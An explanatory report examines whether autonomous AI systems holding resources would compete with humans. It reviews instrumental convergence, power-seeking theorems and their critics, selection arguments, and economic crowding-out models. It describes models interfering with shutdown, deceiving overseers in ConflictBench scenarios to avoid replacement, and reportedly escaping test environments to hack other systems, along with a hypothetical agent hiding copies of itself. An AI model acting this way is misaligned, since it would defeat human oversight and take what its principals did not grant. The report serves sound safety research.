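# Does autonomy with resources make an AI system a competitor to humans, and is autonomy a safety threshold?

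## What does the claim say, and what do its words mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, and reacting to the results. Several prominent computer scientists have warned that such systems could become rivals to humanity. In its plainest form, the claim is that an AI system that acts without human direction and controls more resources than humans do is their competitor. Resources here are computing power, energy, money, data, access to other systems, and people willing to act for the system. "Autonomy" and "competitor" have less settled meanings, and the claim's plausibility depends on what a speaker means by them.

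### Three meanings of autonomy

Take an AI system that manages purchasing for a manufacturing company. It watches the stock, compares suppliers, places orders and pays invoices.

Autonomy ordinarily means how far a system acts without a human directing or approving its steps. It comes in degrees. The company might let the system reorder packaging on its own but require a buyer to approve anything above $10,000. A year later it might drop the limit, and later still let the system negotiate contracts that nobody reads until the end of the quarter. Autonomy is distinct from capability, because the company could make these changes without the system getting any better at its job, and could also have a human check every order a brilliant system places. In this report, "autonomy" without further qualification has this ordinary meaning.

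A system has self-set goals when it pursues final aims that no human gave it. The purchasing system has a given aim, say, keeping the production lines supplied at the lowest cost. It will work out intermediate goals, such as finding a second supplier of steel, but these are not self-set because they serve the company's aim. It would have a self-set goal if it began buying computing time for a project that nobody at the company had asked for. Granting or withdrawing signing authority does not change whether a system has such a goal. Even if a buyer had to approve every order, a system with its own aim could skew the options it presents to her.

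Self-sufficiency is the ability to keep running without hardware, power or money that humans choose to supply. The purchasing system runs on rented servers, so it stops if the finance department stops paying the bill, no matter how much discretion it has over orders. To become self-sufficient, it would need income and machines that the company couldn't control. It could get partway there while still pursuing the goal it was given. For instance, it might hide a copy of itself on servers rented under a false name, so that the steel keeps arriving even if someone switches off the original. The company would then have lost control of the system, even though the system had not set any goal of its own.

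Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, is one of the few public figures to list these abilities separately. In a video clip quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI chief warns future systems may need "military-grade intervention"*, he names four: modifying its own code to improve itself, setting its own goals, acting autonomously, and acquiring its own resources. He worries about the combination, and thinks that within five to ten years, stopping a system with all four would take military force. The National (2025) quotes a shorter list from him that also treats autonomy as one of several abilities: self-improvement, self-set goals and "complete autonomy", but not resources.

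### Competitors, enemies and owners

A competitor is a party whose use of something scarce leaves less for another, whether or not it is hostile. Suppose the purchasing systems of two companies bid for the last copper shipment of the month. The losing company's production line stands idle, but both systems have done their jobs. An enemy goes further and enters into conflict: it tries to disable the other party or take its resources by force or deceit. If one purchasing system broke into the other company's account and cancelled its bid, that would be conflict, even if the system bore no one ill will.

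The distinction helps in interpreting recent events. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", told CNN that the models were amoral rather than evil. He said they did not know they were cheating and were only trying to complete their goals (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). He may be right, though he offers no evidence about what the models knew. Breaking into somebody else's servers is conflict whether or not the models knew they were cheating.

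It also matters for whom the system competes. When the purchasing system outbids a hospital for backup generators, the generators go to the company. The competitors are the company and the hospital, both groups of humans, and the system is the company's tool. The system would compete for itself only if it used the generators or the money for purposes the company did not direct. We cannot always tell from legal ownership which is happening, because ownership is the legal right to a resource, while control is the ability to direct it in practice. For example, a company can own a warehouse whose contents only its software directs.

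Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, deliberately blurs the line between machine and owner. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes his framework, which treats humans and AI agents alike as entities that pursue goals, use up scarce resources and contribute to the economy. In the bad outcome, super-intelligent entities command a growing share of those resources until ordinary people fall below subsistence, without anyone attacking them. The entities could be machines or artificially enhanced humans, and it would make little difference to the people they price out.

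Whether the machine answers to an owner might matter a good deal to the remedy, however. A government can tax an owner, but it is much less clear what it could do about a machine that answers to no owner. A framework that treats the machine as a party in its own right can also lead people to overlook the owner who, for now, pays to run it.

### The claim in four premises

The alarming version of the claim says that an autonomous system with enough resources will take what humans need and win. Laid out as an argument, it requires four premises:

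1. The system seeks resources, beyond what its owners have set aside for its task.
2. They are resources that humans need, and there is not enough for both.
3. Taking them pays better, for the system, than sharing or trading.
4. The system holds enough to prevail if humans resist.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to make an AI system a competitor. Premise 3 is needed to get from competition to conflict, and premise 4 to conclude who wins. A person can accept the first two premises and reject the others, and would then see an AI system as a rival in roughly the way that a neighbouring country is when it buys from the same gas field.

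Autonomy alone establishes none of the four premises. If the company removes every approval requirement from its purchasing system, the system still orders steel for the company with the company's money. Whether it seeks anything more depends on its goals. Whether people would miss what it took depends on how scarce that is, and whether it takes or trades depends on what the other side can offer or how it can punish taking. Adding "with resources" only partly supports premise 4, because whether the system would prevail depends on what both sides hold.

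The stronger senses of the word come closer to supplying a premise. A self-set goal could supply premise 1 if pursuing it took a lot of resources, though a system might equally set itself a modest goal. Self-sufficiency bears on premise 3, since a system that needs nothing from people has one less reason to deal with them. Autonomy in the ordinary sense instead removes a check, so if the four premises do hold, no buyer is left to refuse the order.

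### Who has made the claim

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal known for foundational work on deep learning, has made the statement closest to the claim's bare wording. He told the Wall Street Journal that building machines that are far smarter than people and have their own preservation goals is "like creating a competitor to humanity that is smarter than us". *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reprints the remark. Bengio's conditions are intelligence and self-preservation, not resources. By preservation he means that a system preserves the goals "that it was given", so the competitor he describes need not have set any of its own goals. In response, he founded LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding that plans to build a "non-agentic" AI to help keep other companies' systems safe.

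Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about such risks, has explained in more detail how AI systems could come to compete for data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI models run. He did so in a June 2024 television interview, recorded in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). Engineers, he said, already build a kind of self-preservation into chatbots so that they keep working through faults such as a disruption at a data centre. He argued that if one of two chatbots is slightly more self-interested than the other, it will grab more data centres, because with more of them it can look at more data and get smarter. The chatbots then compete, evolution favours the most competitive one, and humans, in Hinton's words, "will be left in the dust".

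In Hinton's story, the chatbots compete with each other, and humans lose out as bystanders. He does not explain how a chatbot would get past the data centre owners, who decide what runs there. He also does not explain how the winner's greed would pass to its successors, which evolution requires.

By July 2025 Hinton was making a more general case, without the data centres. He told the interviewer Nicholas Thompson, in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), that an agent must be able to form subgoals, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. He said one obvious subgoal is to get more power, because power helps with the other goals. Another is to survive, because a system that has been turned off can't achieve its goals. Philosophers and AI researchers call these instrumental goals, meaning goals sought because they help with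 many different final aims. Hinton added that AI systems might still want something like people to keep the power stations running, but would otherwise have no need of people.

These remarks cover the first of the four premises well. The point about power stations is relevant to the third, and the evolutionary story to the fourth, although that story is mostly about competition among chatbots. Neither interview offers much support for the second. Data centres are scarce, but Hinton does not explain what people would go without if AI systems held more of them.

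Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe at about 20% over twenty years and calls such numbers "gut feelings". In a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he put it at 10 to 20%. There he also distinguished two risks. One is that people misuse AI, which he said accounts for most of the dangers and all of the short-term ones. The other is that AI gets "super smart" and decides that it does not need people. He repeated the second warning in September 2026, saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". But he added that these systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Hinton's argument, like Bengio's, therefore does not require AI to set its own final goals.

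### Losing control to something better

A broader argument arrives at a similar place with no contest over resources. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) sets it out in five steps:

1. AI systems become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. People therefore hand most decisions to them, wherever competence matters.
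3. AI systems also make decisions that nobody handed to them, because their better judgement lets them manipulate situations.
4. Once AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control of the future.
5. A future that humans do not control will be bad by human values.

The opening example is driving, where human control of the car may soon be a disadvantage and a rarity. A system could be superior because it is cheaper or faster, even if it doesn't think better than people. At the manufacturing company, the buyers might leave one by one because the system gets better prices, until nobody who remains knows the suppliers, even though the system has taken nothing. Only the third step, about manipulation, requires the system to have a motive to act beyond its job.

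Hinton makes the same point as an observation about the world. In the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that less intelligent things do not, on the whole, control more intelligent ones. The only good exception he knows is a baby controlling its mother, but the gap in intelligence there is small and it took a lot of evolution to produce that control. According to Hinton, Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, holds that humans build these systems and can build them to be obedient. Hinton answers that engineers write only the program that determines how a neural network learns, and that what the network becomes depends on the structure it extracts from data.

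Alongside the five steps, AI Impacts gives the standard counterargument that people do not generally seem to lose power by possessing software far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions in carrying out their will. A company whose purchasing system outperforms every human buyer, for example, seems simply to have become better run. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who heads the startup World Labs, made a related argument on a panel with Hinton in August 2026. Egan quotes her calling AI a powerful tool that does harm if people do not use it in the right way, which attributes the danger to the people using it.

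Ordinary experience with software supports this reply, but the reply depends heavily on the words "carrying out their will". AI Impacts also quotes an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no adult allies, and must hire someone to run it. He cannot tell from interviews, work trials and references which applicants have his interests at heart and which are merely good at seeming to. He owns the company but has very little control over it. Richard Ngo, another researcher quoted there, describes how AI assistants could end up in the same position as the hired manager, with users delegating more and more important decisions to them until the assistants effectively control large corporations.

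The disagreement is largely about whether owners can tell what a system is doing and stop it if they object. Owners of a purchasing system mostly can, because they can read its invoices and switch off its servers. The counterargument is persuasive for that kind of software, but much weaker for a system whose work no human can check, or one with a reason to look better than it is.

### Autonomy as a boundary

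The second question is whether the danger really changes at the point where people begin to treat a system as autonomous. Some developers write as though high autonomy were a threshold that systems should not cross. For example, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* contrasts the systems the company wants to build with "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". But if autonomy comes in degrees, as the scales for measuring it assume, the risk may rise gradually with it, or may jump at a point that depends more on goals, resources or self-sufficiency.

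## Would an autonomous AI system seek resources for itself?

The company's purchasing system spends the money the company gives it. For the first premise to hold, the system must also seek resources beyond that money, such as extra computing power, its own bank account or access to a supplier's network. There are two arguments that capable systems would do this even if nobody designed them to. One is that resources help with almost any goal, so a system will seek more of them whatever its goal is. The other is that competition eliminates systems that don't seek more.

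### The instrumental argument

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the first argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The philosopher Gallow restates Bostrom's reasoning in *Instrumental Divergence* before criticising it. Bostrom begins with the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. A brilliant system's only final goal might be to make paperclips, so we cannot work out a system's final goal from its intelligence. But we can predict some of its instrumental goals, because a few things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, thinking better, having better technology, and having more resources. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, a claim known as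 the instrumental convergence thesis.

By this argument, the purchasing system has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then no longer keep the production lines supplied. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then do worse at its present one. With ten times the budget, it could hold larger stocks against a strike or a storm. No amount of steel makes the supply perfectly certain, so there is no obvious point at which more money stops helping. In Bostrom's more extreme example, a system whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would often have a reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to eliminate potential threats if it could. Humans might be among those threats, and their bodies are also physical resources the system could use.

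### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) express part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model with a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between states, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

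Suppose, for example, that an agent can either switch itself off for good, which is a single outcome, or keep running and choose any one of three other outcomes. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes at random, independently and from the same distribution, and only the final outcome counts. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a one in four chance that the agent does best by switching itself off and a three in four chance that it does best by running. If running allowed 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance that running is best would be 99 in 100.

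Nothing in the calculation gives the agent a wish to live. Staying on wins because more outcomes lie in that direction.

Turner and colleagues' result does not depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these put the 10 on "off", and eighteen put it on one of the others. The claim in the paper's title that optimal policies "tend" to do something refers to a count of this kind, over all the ways of rearranging the rewards. The general theorem covers choices that cannot be reversed. If the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow the other, then at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. This allows a tie, so the theorem does not guarantee the three-in-four majority found in the four-outcome example.

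Turner and colleagues also give a definition of power. It is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which they measure by averaging over many possible reward functions (a reward function assigns a reward to every state). In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If we draw rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, the switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, while an agent that can pick the best of three outcomes has a power of 3/4.

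The result also applies to less artificial settings, such as the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost that catches the player ends the game. Turner and colleagues keep the game's rules, remove its scoring and ask what an agent with some other reward function would do. For most such functions, an agent that maximises its average reward avoids the ghost, because it can reach thousands of other outcomes only while it is alive. But the paper also includes a small environment in which the action leading to greater power is optimal only one time in three, because it is a detour for most goals.

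The theorem assumes that a goal is a list of rewards, one for each state, and that the agent pursues the list perfectly. It also counts every rearrangement of the list equally, as though a designer were equally likely to choose any of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking. They also note that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks an agent cannot see the whole state of its world.

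They suspect, but do not prove, that optimal policies which give enough weight to the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around. They also say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. So the proof supports the claim that an agent would avoid being switched off much better than it supports the first premise, which is about resources such as money and machines.

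Autonomy enters the theorem only through the list of available actions. Turner and colleagues expect agents of this kind to stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". An approval rule at the manufacturing company can remove an action from the list, but it does not change which outcome the system's goal favours.

### From useful to pursued

Gallow argues that it isn't necessarily rational to pursue something just because it would be useful to have. He says being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Pursuing something useful means giving up other things, and the attempt may fail. If a system's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would just make the person wait longer.

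Gallow argues that, if the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't assume a superintelligent system would see little downside to acquiring resources. A downside is something the system doesn't want, so calling it small already assumes something about what the system wants. For example, a system that loves calculating pi might dislike interrupting its calculations to take over the world's computers.

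Gallow then tests the thesis on Bostrom's own terms. He imagines an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, without favouring any outcome over another. In a one-off choice between two actions, the desires are equally likely to favour either. But he finds that the agent is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. As in the small case above, the last bias arises because the agent compares one outcome with the best of several.

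Gallow does not accept that this is a bias towards survival or resources. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives a round, it faces the same choice again. An agent with randomly drawn desires is likely to play the first round, despite a one-in-six chance of dying, because playing can lead to more choices. In the small case, the option that favoured survival also left more choices open, but when those are different options, the bias is towards the one with more choices.

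Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it is less reassuring about behaviour, because an agent that still has its goal can see that dropping it would make success less likely.

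In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) breaks the argument into three claims of increasing strength. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone seeks to rule the world, and he thinks that is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. His main complaint is that people regularly treat arguments for the first claim, or at best the second,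 as arguments for the third.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this kind of reply and compare AI systems to nation-states. A state that seeks power does not necessarily destroy its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about their people.

These replies weaken predictions of catastrophe more than they weaken the first premise. An AI system can compete with people without wanting the whole world, just as a state can compete with its neighbours for gas without destroying them, so the first premise could be true even if Thorstad's third claim is false. The premise does need something like his second claim. His bank example and Gallow's billionaire are relevant to that claim because a system may have a use for extra money and still leave it alone because of something else it cares about.

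### Counting goals and choosing them

Thorstad also objects to the theorem itself. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. In the small case, nine such states would be enough to reverse the result. The best of the twelve outcomes would then be in Dreamland nine times in twelve, so the same counting argument that predicted the agent would resist shutdown would now predict that it enters Dreamland.

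A defender of the theorem could accept that conclusion, but then the danger has an easy technical fix. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sleeping states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second response, but it gives up the assumption that the counting relied on, which is that each state gets its reward independently of the others. Which states an agent would regard as similar depends on its actual values, and we can't learn those by counting possible reward functions.

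He also objects that an agent maximises its own values, not rearrangements of them, so if it values being off most, it will switch itself off however many rearrangements favour staying on. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make. At most, he says, the theorems show that designers should use some judgment in making those choices.

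This is correct, but designers do not write a system's goals down directly. They train it, and training can go wrong. Thorstad discusses an example close to the first premise. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue keys, a resource, for their own sake as well as to open chests. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such cases tend to involve very simple systems, and that a modern language model understands perfectly well why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence about what the model understands, but the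 laboratory tests discussed below are more informative about whether its behaviour follows its understanding.

In a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate does not come with intelligence. Humans have it because they evolved as social animals whose ancestors gained from dominance, and an AI system has no such history. Turner and colleagues mention the essay among the works that trace fears of power-seeking AI to anthropomorphism, and answer that the tendency they describe comes from the structure of the environment. I think the two sides are partly addressing different claims. LeCun and Zador deny that machines will seek power as an end, while Omohundro and Bostrom say that machines will seek it as a means. But the essay's reasoning raises the question of whether AI systems could acquire an evolutionary history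 of their own.

### Selection for selfishness

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks autonomous AI systems could seek resources for themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, pursuing their own interests with little regard for humans, even if nobody designs them that way.

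Selection requires variation among AI systems, some way for traits to carry over from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks expects all three. For example, two manufacturers might use the same purchasing system, but one tells it never to break the law and the other tells it not to get caught doing so. The two systems usually behave alike, but occasionally there is a chance to profit from an undetectable offence, and only the second system can take it. Over many deals the second company does better, so the first must either loosen its constraint or lose business. Hendrycks adds that generations of AI systems could follow one another far faster than human ones, which would give selection plenty of time to work.

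Hinton's story about chatbots that grab data centres did not explain how the winner's tendency to grab resources would pass to its successors. On Hendrycks's account, companies with weaker designs copy the stronger ones, and later, AI systems that develop new AI systems pass traits on with less human influence. A single careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful rivals' products would outcompete its own.

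But the side-constraint example doesn't show that an AI system would take resources for itself. The system that breaks the law without getting caught makes money for its owner, and competition between companies has selected for ruthlessness on the company's behalf. Hendrycks explains the step from there to a system that takes resources for itself by arguing that many agents will develop self-preservation, because they can achieve their goals only if they continue to function. That is the instrumental argument again, so the two routes to the first premise are less independent than they look.

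The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich question whether the selection of AI systems resembles natural selection. They compare it to domestication. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping and breeding the animals that suited them, and they valued docility. Likewise, developers and customers decide which AI systems to copy, and they can choose with foresight, which natural selection lacks. They may well prefer systems that are obedient and unaggressive. Boudry and Friederich therefore doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish systems, though they agree that systems which reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

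This is reassuring only as far as the breeders can see what they are selecting. A farmer notices when a dog bites, and a company will notice if its purchasing system misses deliveries. The company will probably drop a system that it catches lying, but it may miss some lies, and dropping only the systems it catches favours those that lie undetected. Customers select systems that appear to serve them, and they can rely on that appearance only as far as they can check it. Domestication seems the better description of today's market, in which people choose what to train and pay for the computers. If AI systems came to make most of those choices, Hendrycks's description would fit better.

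People sometimes picture humans and AI as two species competing for one planet. That picture assumes agents with a drive to survive and multiply, which is what the selection argument is supposed to establish. A million copies of the purchasing system, working for a million different companies, have no common interest in the survival of purchasing systems. They spend the day bidding against one another. (Machines might still multiply because it pays people to build them, but that is a matter of markets rather than of motives.)

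### Laboratory tests

Gallow concludes that nobody can settle the dangers by reasoning alone, and calls for careful empirical work on the desires that AI systems are likely to have. Researchers have begun by putting language models into invented dilemmas. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 of them. Each is a short interactive story in which a model plays an AI system with a job. Over several turns and under time pressure, the model reads what is happening, explains its reasoning and picks an action.

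In 51 of the scenarios, the system can protect people only by sacrificing itself. For example, an AI supervising an industrial plant with workers inside can prevent an explosion by diverting power in a way that destroys its own hardware. In another 47, the system's assigned task competes with human welfare for a scarce resource, such as electricity that could go to industry or to homes where lives are at risk. In the remaining 52, the system can avoid being restricted or replaced by deceiving its overseers.

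Zhao and colleagues tested eight models and used GPT-5 to judge whether each model had consistently put human interests first. They based their scenarios on PacifAIst, an earlier set of one-shot questions from 2025, and also ran the same models on those questions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model put people first. The last three columns are for the text-only version of the interactive stories.

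| Model | One-shot questions | Own survival or human safety | Assigned task or human welfare | Honesty or own continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 80 | 72 | 42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88 | 75 | 40 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 80 | 51 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89 | 78 | 64 | 31 |
| Qwen-Plus | 93 | 90 | 68 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 89 | 84 | 70 | 17 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 89 | 82 | 60 | 29 |

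The models mostly sacrificed themselves when people were in immediate danger, but did much worse when the harm was less direct and deception looked safe. The gap between the first column and the others is also relevant to Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, which put people first in 91% of the one-shot questions but in only 65% of the interactive stories overall. Failures came after about five steps on average. A sensible answer to a single question is evidently not a good guide to what a model will do later in a long task.

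In a further test, Zhao and colleagues continued conversations in which a model had chosen to sacrifice itself, adding messages that made the sacrifice seem greater. GPT-5 reversed its decision in 40% of cases and GPT-4o in 8%. When the researchers added video of the damage, GPT-4o's rate rose to 45%. Qwen-Plus, which they tested only on text, reversed its decision in about 2% of cases. Such large variation is hard to reconcile with the idea that any capable system will converge on self-preservation, and seems more likely to come from differences in training.

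One reason for caution about the numbers is that GPT-5 helped write the scenarios and also judged the results, including its own. In a sample of 100 runs, its verdicts matched those of human readers 89% of the time, which is decent but leaves room for error. The low scores for honesty do not depend much on the judge, however, because a separate measure based only on how each story ended gives similar figures. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the scenarios are artificial and that the models could choose only from a fixed list of actions.

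A more basic objection is that models in such tests may be following unclear instructions rather than protecting themselves. The best-known dispute concerns a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism and kept solving maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They reported that the models complied once the instructions made clear which order took priority. Palisade later reported that some models, including newer ones, still interfered even when explicitly told not to. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the behaviour, but not all of it.

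The objection is strongest for ConflictBench's scenarios about scarce resources, where the system's assigned task is to favour, for example, industrial users of electricity, and a model that follows its instructions counts as putting people second. That is a serious failing, and people without electricity are harmed no matter who made the decision, but the model is obeying a bad order and sending the electricity where the owner wanted it to go. The scenarios about deception come closer to a system acting on its own account, although even these state what the model stands to lose and present deception as a way out. None of the 150 scenarios tests whether a model with an ordinary task and an adequate budget would seek more resources if left alone.

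## When do humans and AI systems need the same resources?

The second premise is that AI systems take resources that humans need, and that there is not enough for both. This does not depend on motives, because even an AI system that wants nothing for itself needs chips, electricity, and land for the buildings that house it. People also need electricity and land, but nobody needs an AI chip to stay alive, so how much humans and AI systems compete depends largely on which of these runs short first. In some economists' models of the problem, people do badly even though no machine sets out to take anything.

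### Two populations on one island

Korinek's framework is based on a formal model in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018), which gives people and machines the same properties. Both supply labour, and both absorb resources to maintain existing members and create new ones. Each population grows when each member absorbs more than a subsistence level of resources and shrinks when each absorbs less. People absorb food and machines absorb electricity, but, as Korinek told the Darden School of Business, "the basic economic function is the same".

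In the simplest version, total output is

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Here L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are how much work each human and each machine does. T is something useful that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T. Human and machine labour add together, so a machine can replace a person in any job.

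In Korinek's formula, output is the square root of land times labour when α is one half. As an illustration, suppose an island has 300 units of land, and each person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output to live. Without machines, the island supports 300 people, who produce exactly the 300 units they need. If machines also do one unit of work each and need one unit of output for maintenance, the land still supports only 300 people and machines in total, so each machine leaves room for one person fewer.

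Machines that do four times as much work as a person, for the same upkeep, have a different effect:

| Machines | Output | People the island can support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 200 | 600 | 400 |
| 600 | 900 | 300 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |

The first 200 machines produce more than they use and make room for another 100 people. After that, extra machines crowd people out, because machines and people share the same land. With more than 600 machines, people would be better off with none. In a second presentation that year, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) calls the line through all such combinations of machines and people the absorption frontier. The line only slopes down when machines are unproductive, but it rises at first when they are productive, and he describes those machines as symbiotic.

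The switch happens when (1−α) A_m/s_m exceeds A_h/s_h, where s is the upkeep of one machine or one person. On the island, a machine is worth having only if it does more than twice as much work as a person for the same upkeep, because an extra worker on land that is already full adds only half as much as the average worker there produces.

### Who holds the land

The best point for people is 200 machines and 400 humans. If the island has a competitive market, each worker earns what one more worker of the same kind would add. At this point a machine earns one unit, exactly its upkeep, while a person earns a quarter of a unit, which is not enough to live on. People survive because they own the land, which brings in another three quarters of a unit each. According to Korinek, this can be described either as humans owning everything, including the machines, or as the machines being free but having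 nothing left after upkeep.

A change in who owns resources could alter the competition between humans and machines, even if the machines became no more intelligent. Korinek distinguishes two ways in which machines could gain command of resources. Within property law, they could start with some property and accumulate more by being more productive than people or more patient about spending. For example, a purchasing system that kept a commission on each order and spent none of it on comforts would grow rich. Outside property law, machines could use superior intelligence to extract payments, or they could use force. Korinek's example is a computer virus, which takes up other people's computing power without being conscious.

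He also proves a bleak result about the long run. If machines keep getting more productive, the value of human labour and the number of humans both fall towards zero, except under one of three conditions:

- Humans keep all the property, so that machines earn only their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for the fixed resources that go into human goods.
- Machines need something that only human labour can produce.

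If machines had no use for farmland or the energy used to farm it, for example, premise 2 would be false and the squeeze would not happen. Hinton has remarked that AI systems might need people to keep the power stations running. Machines would then depend on human labour, but this would protect people only until robots could do the job.

Korinek's policy options follow from his view that the danger comes from the scarcity of resources nobody can make more of. A government could pay everyone a regular subsistence income. It could set up what he calls a "human reservation", where people have restricted property rights, for instance to land they could not sell to a machine. Or it could steer technology, perhaps towards machines that need less of the resources people need.

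The model fits machines better than it fits people. Companies build more machines when machines are profitable, but people in rich countries have long had fewer children than people in poor ones, so the human population does not simply follow income. It may be more realistic to read the last column of the table as living standards. The squeeze also depends on T staying fixed, which is fairly realistic for land but not for electricity.

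### Machines that copy themselves too readily

In Korinek's model, people are safe as long as they own everything. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people end up with nothing to consume, even though they own all the electricity and firms and can unplug any machine.

Each machine in their economy uses electricity, which is in fixed supply, to produce consumer goods and new machines. Its software sets the proportions and copies itself onto every new machine. A well-behaved machine makes one replacement for itself and then produces goods. If a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.01 replacements, its line doubles in about 70 generations and grows a thousandfold in about 700, while the well-behaved machines only replace themselves, so more and more electricity goes into making machines.

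If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market eliminates machines that copy themselves too much. Nobody pays for copies of such a machine, so its owner gives it less electricity and its line dies out. If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, the over-copiers spread until the economy produces nothing else. The result is surprising when buyers can measure how many copies a machine makes, but with a small error.

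Suppose the measurement can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with larger errors steadily less likely. A machine that makes 1.05 copies will produce a reading too high for a normal machine about one time in eight. If firms destroy its offspring whenever that happens, its line shrinks. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected only about once in 200 times, so its line still grows by about half a percent per generation. Ely and Szentes show that, however accurate the measurement, some deviation is small enough to spread, because the risk of detection shrinks faster than the advantage as the deviation gets smaller. The only stable outcome is therefore one in which machines make only machines.

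The proof requires errors to become vanishingly rare near the limit. If an error of 0.1 were as likely as no error, firms would catch the 1.01 machine about one time in 20, and its line would shrink. The model also leaves out people who could rewrite the software and governments that could step in. People would presumably notice that machines were replacing consumer goods in production long before the last consumer goods disappeared. I would not treat the paper as a forecast, but it does show that ownership and an off switch protect people only if they can tell which machines to switch off. Comparing AI development to dog breeding overlooks the same condition.

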